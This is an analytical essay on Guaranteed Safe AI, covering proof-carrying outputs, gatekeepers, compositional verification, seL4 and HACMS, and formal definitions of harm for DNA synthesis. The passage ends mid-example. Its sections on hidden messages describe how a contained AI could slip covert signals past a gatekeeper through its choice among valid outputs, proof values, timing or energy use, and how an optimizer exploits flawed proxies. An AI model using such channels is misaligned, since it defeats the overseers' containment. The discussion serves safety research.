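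Omohundro concedes the same point in a comment on her post. He cites provable bounds for simpler networks, but considers the approach unlikely to be practical for transformers. He therefore favors gatekeepers, which check the AI's solutions, not its calculations.

Both therefore accept a premise of their critic's argument but deny that it damages their programs. They are right about the logic. Under the 2024 definition, the policy can be the large model combined with its gatekeeper, and a proof about that combination needs to cover only what the gatekeeper lets through, as long as the model has no other way to affect the world.

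Dalrymple and colleagues leave open whether interpretable policies or interpretable world models are easier to obtain. If policies are easier, researchers could verify the rule by which an AI acts, but if world models are easier, it makes more sense to leave the AI opaque and check its outputs. The evidence so far suggests that world models are easier for systems that engineers designed. One limit on the inflow was enough to prove the tank safe, while a full explanation of a network that picks the largest of four numbers still gave a weak bound. Neither an interpretable policy nor an interpretable world model is available for a conversation with a stranger.

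### Models that prove each answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose an approach between verifying the system and verifying its outputs. They train a network to prove to a verifier that each of its answers is correct. Each proof covers a single output, as with a gatekeeper, but the network itself learns to produce the proof.

The verifier is a short program that people write for one task. It may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects an answer, and it must have two properties:

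- *Completeness*: for every input, some prover can always convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above a small number s.

Soundness holds even against provers that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works. Completeness shows only that some prover succeeds, and a trained network may not. The network's *verifiability* is the share of typical inputs for which it gives an answer that the verifier accepts. If this share is β, the network is correct on at least a share β − s of typical inputs.

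Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The model proves this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier confirms the sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer always fails one of the checks, so s is zero.

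An ordinary transformer with 6.3 million parameters gave the correct divisor 99.8% of the time for numbers up to 10,000, but did not prove its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, a model of the same size was correct 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised the share of answers it proved to just under 80%. Showing the model intermediate steps of the calculation during training raised that share to 96%.

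The ordinary model is wrong only 0.2% of the time, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong. The last model gives no proven answer 4% of the time, and every answer it does prove is certainly correct. The last model is usually preferable in a high-risk setting, because its user knows when to look for another method.

The main limitation is that each task needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model. Such verifiers exist in principle for a very wide range of mathematical problems, but someone first has to define the correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which people don't reliably do.

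Amit and colleagues write that a variant of their reward-based training, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has since spread to full-scale language models. The checker scores the model's answers to practice problems during training, which improves the model's average performance. But a user who later asks a question without running a checker gets no guarantee about the answer.

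### Hidden messages in correct outputs

A proof that an output is correct does not limit what else the output conveys. Suppose an AI plans deliveries for a warehouse, and 1,024 different schedules meet the specification. The AI can use its choice of schedule to send a 10-bit message (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to a recipient that shares a secret numbering of the schedules, such as a copy of the same AI at another company. Hiding a message in innocent content is called *steganography*. The gatekeeper would not detect it, because all the schedules are valid.

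Proofs can carry messages too. The numbers −1 and 3 can be used to prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, as can 4 and −11, 9 and −25, and infinitely many other pairs, so an AI system could encode a message in its choice of pair. A careful gatekeeper would therefore discard the proof after checking it and pass on only the answer.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes, as a remedy, also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI must show that its solution s meets the specification and that any s′ that also meets it equals s. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so each answer conveys at most one bit of the AI's choosing. It could still use that bit by declining tasks it can solve, but this would make it less useful, and operators may notice if another system solves them.

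The warehouse could make its schedule unique by asking for the cheapest one, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. That would make the proof much harder. A checker can confirm that a schedule meets every deadline by going through it once, but a proof that no cheaper schedule exists has to rule out every alternative. Making the schedule unique also wouldn't correct a bad specification.

When uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the *entropy* of the AI's choice. If the AI picks option i with probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. For example, the entropy is 10 bits if 1,024 schedules are equally likely and 2 bits if only four are.

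However, entropy is an average, so an AI with low entropy can still occasionally send a long message. Suppose the AI picks a standard schedule 99% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other 1,023. The entropy is only 0.18 bits, but when the AI departs from the standard schedule, its choice can still distinguish 1,023 messages. Also, nobody can directly observe an untrusted AI's probabilities. Limiting the number of acceptable solutions would be safer. With three solutions and the option to decline, the AI can convey at most 2 bits per answer, whatever its probabilities.

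### Timing and repeated use

One commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that an AI can send information through more than the content of its answer. If it can choose which second of a minute to reply in, the timing can carry almost 6 more bits. Its energy use could carry additional bits. Researchers who study its internal activity with interpretability tools might also read something it placed there for them. A separate program could remove the timing channel by releasing every reply at a fixed moment, but the other two channels are harder to close.

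Repeated use is a more basic problem, because one bit per answer adds up. Twenty answers can encode any one of over a million messages, and a thousand can spell out about 125 characters of ordinary text. The commenter inferred that people would have to limit how often they consult the AI, although the post sets no such limit. The limit would also have to depend on time, since a thousand bits in a minute could influence a person more than the same number spread over a year. The commenter acknowledged that nobody knows what number is safe. If there are several copies of the AI, a separate limit for each works only if the copies cannot coordinate.

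Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would allow proofs of both correctness and uniqueness. Software is a poor candidate, even though proofs of correctness have advanced most there. A programmer can rename variables, reorder steps or choose a different algorithm without violating the specification, so countless programs satisfy it. Any of them could carry a message to a person or another AI that later reads the code. Asking for the shortest program would leave fewer acceptable programs, but proving that no shorter one exists is generally far harder than proving that a program works.

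## Verified components or a guarantee for the whole system

A power grid contains thousands of programs, controllers and machines, so a proof about one of them guarantees little about the grid. Engineers can verify each part and combine the proofs, or they can start from a specification for the whole system and work down to its parts. GS AI's proponents use both methods but disagree about how much the resulting guarantee would cover, and several of them debated this in the comments on Ammann's 2025 reply to critics.

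### Joining proofs about parts

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each proof shows that one part of the system does G if the rest of the system does A. The proofs can be combined when another part's guarantee satisfies the assumption A.

The earlier proof about the stormwater tank assumed that at most 8 cubic meters flow in each hour, because the pipe can carry no more. Suppose the city installs a wider pipe and puts a second tank upstream, with its own controller. Two proofs are now needed:

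- *Lower tank:* if the upper tank releases at most 8 cubic meters in every hour, the lower tank's level never exceeds 58.
- *Upper tank:* the controller releases at most 8 cubic meters in every hour.

Together, the two proofs show that the lower tank's level never exceeds 58. Neither proof depends on how the other tank works internally, so the city can replace the upper controller with any other that provably meets the same guarantee. The method also saves a great deal of computation, because ten parts with 100 states each have 10²⁰ combined states, while ten separate proofs deal with only 1,000 in total.

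Parts often depend on each other in both directions. Suppose the motor of the upper valve stands in a pit that would flood if the lower tank overflowed. The upper tank's guarantee then assumes that the lower tank has not overflowed, and the lower tank's guarantee assumes that the upper tank's has held. This reasoning is valid, though it looks circular, if each guarantee covers the next hour and assumes only that the other has held so far. The lower tank's level starts at 58 or lower, so the motor is dry and the upper tank releases at most 8 in the first hour. The level is therefore still at most 58 when the second hour begins, and the same reasoning applies to each later hour.

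Without this order in time, circular reasoning can go wrong. Suppose two programs are each guaranteed to send a message once the other has sent one. Both guarantees hold if neither program ever sends anything, so nobody can conclude that a message will arrive.

### Where the joining fails

Suppose a system has 20 parts. For each part, engineers prove that the probability of it violating its specification in a given year, while neighboring parts meet theirs, is at most 10⁻⁶. If the proof combining these guarantees is correct, the system can fail only if some part violates its specification before any other part does. The probability that the system fails in a given year is therefore at most 20 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 50,000 years. This bound does not require the parts to fail independently.

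Suppose that a large pump shares an electrical circuit with the control computer. If the pump starts at a bad moment, the voltage dips, the computer restarts, and it misses a flood warning. The pump has still met its specification. The proof about the computer includes no assumption about electricity that anyone could check. If the probability of this failure is 1% a year, the limit on the system's annual probability of failure rises to about 1.002%, and the interaction contributes 500 times as much as all the parts together. Making every part a thousand times more reliable would lower the total only to 1.000002%.

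Twenty parts form 190 pairs. Most pairs will not interact in any way that matters, but somebody has to find the ones that do, and ordinary testing is good at this. If 300 copies of the system run for a year, the chance that the voltage problem occurs at least once is about 95%. Testers would need three million system-years to have the same chance of catching a failure with an annual probability of 10⁻⁶, so a proof is far more useful for failures that rare.

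Software has the same problem even when no hardware is involved. In *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a system made of understandable parts is not necessarily understandable. He writes that many bugs come from "feature interactions", a term he credits to the computer scientist Pamela Zave. In a standard example from telephone services, Alice blocks calls from Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Alice. When Carol calls Bob, her call may reach Alice, even though blocking and forwarding each work as specified. Hatfield-Dodds grants that verification and testing can cut error rates by orders of magnitude, but at a cost that is also orders of magnitude higher.

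An assumption can also be correct when engineers make it and false after someone reuses the part. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 after its guidance software tried to store a horizontal speed reading in a 16-bit number too small to hold it. Engineers had written the software for the older Ariane 4, where the reading could not get that large, so they left that step unprotected. If they had stated their assumption about speed explicitly, the Ariane 5 team could have checked it.

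A version of this problem arises with AI agents, where the parts are successive actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights an experiment with agents that carry out transactions for customers. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. Suppose an agent has to move a passenger to another flight. It cancels the old booking, which a gatekeeper correctly allows. The gatekeeper then correctly blocks the new booking because it breaks a fare rule, and the passenger is left without a flight. The experimental result comes from a single study, though the survey found the same pattern in two newer benchmarks. The survey also found that runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

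### The evidence from seL4 and HACMS

The best evidence that component proofs work comes from seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, a team at the Australian research institute NICTA proved that the kernel's C code does only what a formal specification allows, which rules out crashes and many common security holes. The proof exposed more than 100 defects that testing had missed. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled machine code on some processors and showed that a correctly configured kernel prevents one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

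The original proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or more than 20 for each line of code, which is why the work took so many person-years. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one formal-methods specialist's account of working with many AI agents, argues that with AI's help, verification now saves more effort than it takes. The author does not claim that other researchers would have the same experience. But the paper mentions an AI-generated formal library for economics with 986,000 lines, nearly five times as long as the seL4 proof, so length alone is no longer much of an obstacle.

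DARPA's HACMS program (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, tested whether verified parts could protect a whole vehicle. One team rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter. It described how the parts connected and used an assume-guarantee tool to check that each part's guarantees satisfied the other parts' assumptions about it. A red team with access to the source code then attacked the quadcopter for six weeks and failed to take control of it.

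In a harder test, on an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, the attackers started with full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could crash the camera software but could not reach the flight controls, because seL4 kept the two apart. This result is especially relevant to AI because an untrusted AI could be isolated in the same way as the camera software, which was unverified and under the attackers' control.

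These tests do not support the claim in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that formal methods can eliminate *all* exploitable bugs. Six weeks without a successful attack is empirical evidence rather than proof, and much of the helicopter's software had not been proved correct. The kernel proofs also assume that the processor works as modeled, and they do not cover leaks through timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that let one program infer another's secrets from differences in timing. A proof about the kernel also cannot stop someone from jamming the helicopter's radio or feeding its navigation system a false position, and it does not show that the flight software controls the helicopter well.

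### Starting from the whole system

Assume-guarantee reasoning needs a formal guarantee for every part, which is a problem when one part is a neural network. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when a camera image contains a pedestrian. Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the 2024 framework paper, and his colleagues therefore recommend writing the specification for the whole system. "The car never hits anything" refers to positions and speeds, which are easy to formalize. Engineers can then work out what the system's learned parts must do.

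Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second and can slow down by 8 meters per second every second. Once the brakes engage, it stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to engage, the car covers another 5 meters first, so the camera system must detect a stationary obstacle at least 30 meters ahead.

Seshia's group has a method for finding out where a detector's errors matter. It analyzes the system once with a detector that is always right and once with one that is always wrong:

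| Obstacle | With a perfect detector | With a useless detector | Does the detector matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane, 80 meters ahead | Car stops | Collision | Yes |
| Appears 20 meters ahead | Collision | Collision | No, the car needs a lower speed limit |
| In a field beside the road | No collision | No collision | No |

Researchers can focus their search for detector errors on cases like the one in the first row. A network that mistakes a bush in the field for a cow may score badly on an image test without making the car less safe.

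The method finds failures more easily than it rules them out. "Detect any obstacle at least 30 meters ahead" is a clear requirement, but proving that a network meets it would again require a definition of an obstacle in pixels. In practice, researchers generate scenes in a simulator, which already has every object's position, and look for a collision. A statistical estimate of the failure rate must also account for errors with a common cause, because someone in a dark coat at dusk may be equally hard to see in every image the camera takes.

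Starting from the whole system also doesn't protect against an interaction that the model leaves out. It helps mainly by making engineers ask what could cause a collision, rather than whether each part meets its own specification. Hatfield-Dodds holds a stronger version of this view. In a 2024 discussion he wrote that "Safety is a system property", and he counts the people and institutions around the machine as part of the system. He doubted that anyone could write an adequate world model or specification for a system defined that way.

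### Is GS AI one layer among several?

Safety engineers often compare protective measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. In a comment on Ammann's post, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on GS AI, described a talk that presented GS AI as some of the slices, "without trying to be one magic bullet". Dougherty added that if people agree with this view, the name is a misnomer, because nobody associates "guarantee" with Swiss cheese.

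Ammann replied that this did not match how she thought of GS AI, and asked for the argument. Dougherty pointed to her own statement that GS AI is no panacea, and suggested that anything short of a panacea is Swiss cheese. Another commenter tried to reconcile their views by suggesting that GS AI may not itself be a Swiss-cheese approach but may still be one slice in society's overall defenses. Ammann's other statements fit this reading. After interviewing her and Goldhaber, the host of The Cognitive Revolution believed that both see GS AI as one part of a defense in depth.

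Tegmark has asked for more, saying in a 2023 talk that if the adversary is superintelligent, trying to avoid harm is not enough, and "provable" has to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Omohundro is between the two positions. He wrote in a forum comment that engineers will probably have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time, which he called closer to the Swiss-cheese approach, but he regards every unproven aspect as a potential vulnerability. Martinez Suñe observed in his reply to Dickson that different people in the coalition emphasize different things.

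If three layers of defense each miss 10% of attacks independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If half of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a shared power supply, about 5% get through. An intelligent attacker would look for the common cause and get through more often, so one very strong layer may protect better than several weak ones. This supports Tegmark's position if such a layer is available. But every GS AI guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong, and the other layers protect people when it is.

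Dougherty accepts this when arguing for GS AI. If each module and each connection between modules has a proof, any remaining error must come from a mismatch between the formal description and the world. Dougherty expects that mismatch to do more harm than a mismatch between the specification and the components, as in the example with the pump. The proofs are still worth having because, with them, engineers know where to look for errors.

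Dougherty is right about the name, though for a slightly different reason. A guarantee with stated conditions is still a guarantee, and engineers routinely give them. But the name "guaranteed safe AI" applies the guarantee to the AI, when it covers one property of one system under one model. When people say "guaranteed" in public, listeners will take them to mean what Tegmark means.

### What the guarantees would leave out

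In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, Dalrymple conceded that ambitious value alignment seems necessary to make general-purpose chatbots safe beyond a certain level of capability. Ambitious value alignment means getting an AI to share human values in general, which GS AI does not attempt. He placed the boundary at ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models considerably more dangerous than those of the time. He thought it plausible that, until someone solves that problem, such systems should influence people's minds only through the results of tasks that people had agreed on beforehand.

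He did not think this would rule out large economic benefits. He gave the example of robots that install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly altering existing structures, and talk to people only from a tightly structured script. He thought people could specify this task without making the robots too cautious to do anything, but granted that such tasks might not be enough to end the period of acute danger from AI.

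The commenter he was answering was not satisfied. A malicious system could still manipulate people through the results of its plans, for example by hiding messages in otherwise correct plans or leaving out important facts. The commenter thought a ban on direct influence alone did not deserve the label "guaranteed safe".

Ammann defines the intended range of GS AI by the AI's capabilities instead of by its task. She means it for systems capable enough to help criminals or terrorists cause large-scale harm, but not so capable that they could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Within that range, she describes GS AI as high-security containment from which people can still extract useful work. Her upper limit is sensible, because an AI that understood physics better than its verifiers could find real effects that their world model omits. But nobody has proposed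 a test for when a system crosses that limit.

### Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list

Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, listed 14 projects to start on. Most would build tools or reusable parts:

- translators between formal languages, so that a programmer working in Dafny could use theorems proved in Lean
- a library of safety specifications that engineers can combine and adapt
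- formal models of whole engineering disciplines, beginning with mechanical engineering
- tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and other hardware with proven properties
- small demonstration networks, such as a provably secure camera system, with guarantees from the hardware up to the software
- a mechanical lock that nobody can pick, with a proof

None of the 14 is a general-purpose assistant. The cryptographer Wei Dai commented that the post opened with superhuman AI arriving within a few years, but the work Omohundro described in the discussion, such as proving that a voting scheme runs correctly, was far less ambitious. Dai could not see how this was an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that only the first stage was so modest, since a contract everyone can trust has to run on hardware nobody can break. He added that he would welcome a pause if one were possible.

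Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and had declined to be a co-author of the 2024 paper, called the lock a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 on it. He wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has made at least three copies of a lock with a formally verified design and a proof that it cannot be picked. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist by then, Goldhaber wins if credible experts have tried and failed to pick one by the end of 2027. The odds favor Goldhaber if his chance of winning is better than one in eleven, so he could accept the bet without expecting to win.

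A lock is a good test because it is small and physical, and its purpose is clear. Even so, commenters immediately asked what counts as picking. One thought defining "picking" would be a large part of the difficulty.

### Do narrow applications add up?

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed domains to argue that GS AI is feasible and general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann cites electricity grids and supply chains when she discusses feasibility, while Tegmark describes a superintelligent adversary starting a nuclear war when he discusses importance. Neither has to defend the other's rhetoric, but Ammann's post makes both arguments, since it also presents GS AI as an answer to AI that could copy itself to other computers and improve itself.

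The two halves are consistent if the dangerous AI stays in containment, because the *domain* is then narrow no matter how general the AI behind the gatekeeper is. But this consistency does not show that narrow domains are enough.

Ammann argues that many narrow applications add up. Each guarantee covers one setting, but people could use the same general workflow to produce guarantees for power, water, transport and medicine. She also expects verified infrastructure to make attacks harder, whoever carries them out. Hatfield-Dodds replied that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", then clarified that it can be part of one. Another commenter objected that security and AI safety are inseparable, because a developer who builds a safe and powerful AI gains little if a hostile state steals a copy and uses it for other ends.

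Ammann has the stronger argument here. A power station that AI cannot hack is safer even if the AI attacking it has no guarantee, so these applications are useful even if not everyone adopts them. They should also take less work to build as people reuse models and specifications.

Her reply is much weaker on general AI. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software wherever it outperforms machine learning, but predicted that it would not do so for some tasks, whose risks would still need to be addressed. Ammann and Dalrymple themselves count conversation among these tasks. Most open-ended work as an agent also belongs among them, because nobody can list in advance what the AI may need to do. Verifying more applications would protect some possible targets of an AI that people use without a gatekeeper, but would not constrain the AI itself. Developers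 also have a commercial reason to sell the general version. Hatfield-Dodds argued that even an AI meant only to answer questions becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it what to do next and connects the answers to a robot.

The applications also have to work together. A thousand of them form almost 500,000 pairs, and in the important pairs each application depends on the other. A grid controller may need the telephone network to reach its substations, and the telephone network needs electricity. After a long blackout, it could be that neither can restart until the other does, even if both had met every guarantee in their certificates.

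## Specifying harm, with DNA synthesis as the test case

Harm is much harder to define than picking a lock, and people already disagree about what counts as that. Proponents and critics of GS AI have argued about how to define harm using the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. Laboratories use such DNA to develop medicines and study disease, but someone could use a dangerous sequence to try to start an epidemic. Many commercial suppliers already check orders against databases of known pathogens. Several proponents want a machine that provably makes nothing dangerous, but they mean different things by this.

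### Five promises about one machine

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro proposes a list of permitted sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board, for example. Tamper-resistant hardware would refuse to make anything else. He has also suggested that a governing body could cryptographically sign each approved sequence, and that a committee could sign sequences for new research. The proof would show that every sequence the machine makes is on the list or carries a valid signature. It would not involve any facts about the biology of those sequences.

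The board defines harm when it decides what to list. If it omits a harmless sequence, a laboratory that needs it has to wait. If it approves a harmful one by mistake, every machine will make it on request, and every proof will still be valid. The machines also refuse all new designs until somebody approves them, which would slow research because researchers often order sequences that nobody has made before.

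Dalrymple and colleagues include the reverse arrangement among their easy early targets, synthesizers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Such a machine makes any sequence that isn't on a forbidden list. It refuses very few useful orders, but an omission from the list is now dangerous instead of inconvenient, and the list can't include dangers that haven't been discovered.

Ammann proposes a conservative model in place of a list. Suppose a certain kind of harm can occur only if a particular biological step is possible. Scientists model only that step, counting it as possible whenever they are in doubt, and don't have to predict anything else about a DNA sequence. The proof shows that the step is impossible in the model for every sequence the machine makes. If the model is a sound over-approximation, the step is also impossible in reality, so this kind of harm cannot occur.

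Here the scientists define harm by choosing which kind to exclude and which step it depends on. If the same harm can happen without that step, the proof doesn't cover it. Ammann acknowledges that her rule would also block some helpful gene therapies. She would eventually refuse only flagged sequences for which nobody can prepare a countermeasure, but she says this is beyond current capabilities. That guarantee would be weaker, because it would depend on the countermeasure reaching people in time.

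The broadest guarantee is in a worked example in the 2024 framework paper. An AI agent verifies, for each sequence, whether the risk of harmful applications stays below "a conservatively specified bound". This requires a world model that relates molecular structure to disease and, because applications depend on people, some account of what customers will do. The specification also requires the machine to accept sequences that could benefit health, which is an advantage because a machine that makes nothing would satisfy every other guarantee discussed here.

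The bound has to be very low, because small risks add up over many orders. A bound of one in a million per order guarantees nothing about the total risk from ten million orders. A bound of one in a billion would keep that total to at most 1%, but far fewer sequences would qualify.

The Bayesian version is inferred from Bengio's general guardrail design. As with the reactor, the guardrail might approve an order under the average estimate of harm but refuse it under the cautious rule, which uses the highest estimate among plausible theories. Theories that give similar estimates for familiar sequences may give different ones for new sequences, so the cautious rule would probably refuse many of the new designs that researchers want.

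| Version | What the proof or estimate establishes | Who defines harm | Cost of a wrong definition | Useful orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted list | The machine makes only listed or signed sequences | A safety board | The machine makes whatever the board approves by mistake | All new designs, until approval |
| Forbidden list | The machine makes nothing on the list | Whoever compiles the list | Every omission is a gap | Very few |
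| Conservative model | One step that a harm requires is impossible in the model | Scientists who choose the harm and the step | Harm by another route | Whole classes, including some therapies |
| Risk bound | The risk from each sequence is below a set limit in the model | Whoever sets the limit and models harmful uses | The stated risk is too low | Those whose risk nobody can bound tightly |
| Bayesian estimate (inferred) | The estimated probability of harm is below a threshold | Whoever describes harm to the estimator | A precise estimate of the wrong thing | Many new designs, under the cautious rule |

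A manufacturer could advertise any of these machines as provably safe. The two lists are by far the easiest to verify because their proofs concern only the machine, but this also means that people must make the biological judgment.

### Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's doubts

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving each sequence harmless. He said that doing so would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

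Dickson makes the argument in more detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, he writes, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over a period of years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data on the body's starting state. A multi-year project at Google mapped a cubic millimeter of brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

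He also doesn't think a weaker guarantee would help. He is much less interested in an estimate that a machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time than in a guarantee that it never does, because a single failure could be catastrophic and some people will try to cause one. In a comment, he adds that a proof with 50% confidence would probably take nearly as much modeling as one with almost 100%.

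Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe for humans. He said they had assumed a list of permitted sequences and wanted to keep a rogue AI from getting around it. Their paper partly supports him, because it describes contracts in which hardware checks cryptographic signatures. But "provably safe for humans" ordinarily means that a sequence won't harm people's bodies, and Hatfield-Dodds read it that way. The wording "provably approved by a board" would have been accurate and might have avoided the dispute.

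One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man, saying the 2024 paper had proposed to exclude only certain pathogens. The paper does contain that narrow proposal, but Dickson was quoting its broader example, in which an AI verifies that the risk of harmful applications is below a bound. His doubts about that example are reasonable, because nobody has a model that can calculate this risk for an unfamiliar sequence, let alone a model of everyone who might order it.

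Ammann answers that researchers need a whole-body simulation only if they want precision, for example to predict how often a particular patient will cough. Her conservative model would need to represent only one small part of the process. This answers Dickson's argument about simulation well, and it also counts against his claim that partial guarantees need almost complete models, because a rough model can rule out one kind of harm entirely without ruling out others.

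It does not give her a proof of harmlessness, though. Dickson points out that a sequence could cause harm in several ways. Each would need its own conservative model, and no proof could show that scientists had thought of them all. Every added model would also block more useful orders.

### Ways to obtain a specification

A list of sequences is at least easy to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues give a harder example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the world and the person who receives it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People would also sometimes disagree about whether anyone had been harmed.

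The paper's scale of specifications includes four main ways to obtain one, and each could apply to the DNA machine:

- *Hand-written rules.* An engineer writes "make a sequence only if it is on the list" as a formula. This works well for narrow properties that people already know how to define, and a reviewer can read the whole rule.
- *Learned concepts inside a logical formula.* The formula is "make no sequence that is hazardous", but a neural network trained on examples decides what counts as hazardous. A proof can show that the machine never makes anything the network flags. Whether the network flags the right sequences remains an empirical question.
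- *AI drafts that people audit.* An AI assembles a specification from many small parts, and people check each one. The AI can also look for cases where two drafts disagree. For instance, "harms people" and "harms healthy adults" differ on anything that is dangerous only to infants, and a reviewer who sees that case will probably choose the first.
- *Natural language read by a model.* The rule is "make nothing dangerous", and a black-box AI interprets it. This is the easiest rule to write and covers the most, but nobody can verify in advance how the AI will apply it.

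Ammann makes a similar complaint about Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it is unclear how they translate into the model's behavior. She argues that many people can at least criticize an explicit formal specification. This advantage shrinks when the specification contains a concept learned by a neural network, because critics can't read the network.

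Developers can also try to infer a specification from what people choose or approve of. *Reward learning* does this by fitting a reward function, which gives each outcome a score. Dalrymple and colleagues list three difficulties. Most kinds of data fit many different reward functions, and even unlimited data may not reveal the right one. The result can depend heavily on assumptions about how people choose. The learned function is usually as hard to read as any other neural network.

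A team that cannot settle on one definition may use several specifications together, or a probability distribution over them. Requiring a sequence to pass every draft definition of "safe" blocks a harmful sequence that one draft wrongly allows, provided that another draft excludes it. This again leads to more refusals.

Formal definitions of harm generally compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened, but the right comparison can be unclear. For example, if a laboratory could have bought the same DNA elsewhere, it is debatable whether the machine that supplied it caused the resulting harm. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about such cases, and anyone writing a formal definition has to choose an answer.

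Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They compare their plan to drug regulation, where a company must prove to government experts that a drug meets safety standards. But drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials and weigh risks against benefits for particular patients. A proof checker can do neither unless somebody has written the standard of evidence and the acceptable trade-off into the specification.

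They also address the worry that work on provable safety is premature until someone can formalize "Don't harm humans". They answer that easily specified rules, such as those about access to computers, would already make people much safer. This is a good reason to start with those rules, but it doesn't solve the problem of specifying harm.

### How optimization exploits a proxy

When nobody can define harm directly, engineers often use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

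Suppose a company uses predicted complaints as a proxy for danger from its delivery robots. An AI considers many routes, and a million of them have no predicted complaints. Of these, 999,000 are safe. The other 1,000 are dangerous, but they run through places where people rarely complain, perhaps because they don't know whom to call. If the AI picks one of the million at random, the chance of a dangerous route is only 0.1%, so the proxy looks very reliable.

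Now suppose the AI picks the fastest route that passes. Driving dangerously saves time, so the 100 fastest routes may all be among the dangerous 1,000. In that case, the chance of a dangerous choice would rise from 0.1% to 100%, although neither the proxy nor its error rate has changed. A verifier would still correctly certify that the chosen route has no predicted complaints.

A more powerful search makes this worse. An AI that compares only ten routes will rarely find a dangerous one, while an AI that compares all one million will always find the fastest. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning.

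They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An instruction to minimize complaints always rewards a further reduction, even one achieved by discouraging people from calling. A rule that allows at most one complaint a year gives the AI no reason to reduce complaints further once it meets the limit. This removes one source of pressure, but the search for speed still favors plans that exploit errors in the rule. Ammann's proposal to separate safety requirements from performance requirements has the same weakness, because the performance goal still determines which of the permitted plans the AI chooses. Picking a passing route at random would keep the risk at 0.1%, but the company would lose most of the time savings it wanted.

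The versions of the DNA machine differ in how well they would withstand such a search. If a board has examined every entry on a short list of permitted sequences, even a very capable AI can only choose among them. A conservative model is vulnerable where it leaves out a route to harm. A learned hazard screen is probably the most exposed, because it has to classify designs unlike any in its training data. If potency and danger tend to go together, an AI that searches for the most potent medicine that passes the screen may find dangerous designs the screen misses, even if no one intends harm.

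### Russell's assistance games

Russell proposes not giving the machine a fixed definition of what people want. In an *assistance game*, the machine must learn a shared goal that only the person knows. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the framework under its original name, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. They report that the best strategies include the person teaching and the machine asking questions, and that the aim is a machine that accepts correction instead of pursuing a fixed goal.

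Suppose a laboratory robot finds a box of old samples in a freezer. There is a 90% chance that the researcher who owns them would be glad of the space, in which case discarding them is worth 10 points to her. There is a 10% chance that she still needs them, in which case discarding them costs her 40 points. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The robot has three options:

- Discarding the box is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 points on average.
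- Leaving it is worth 0.
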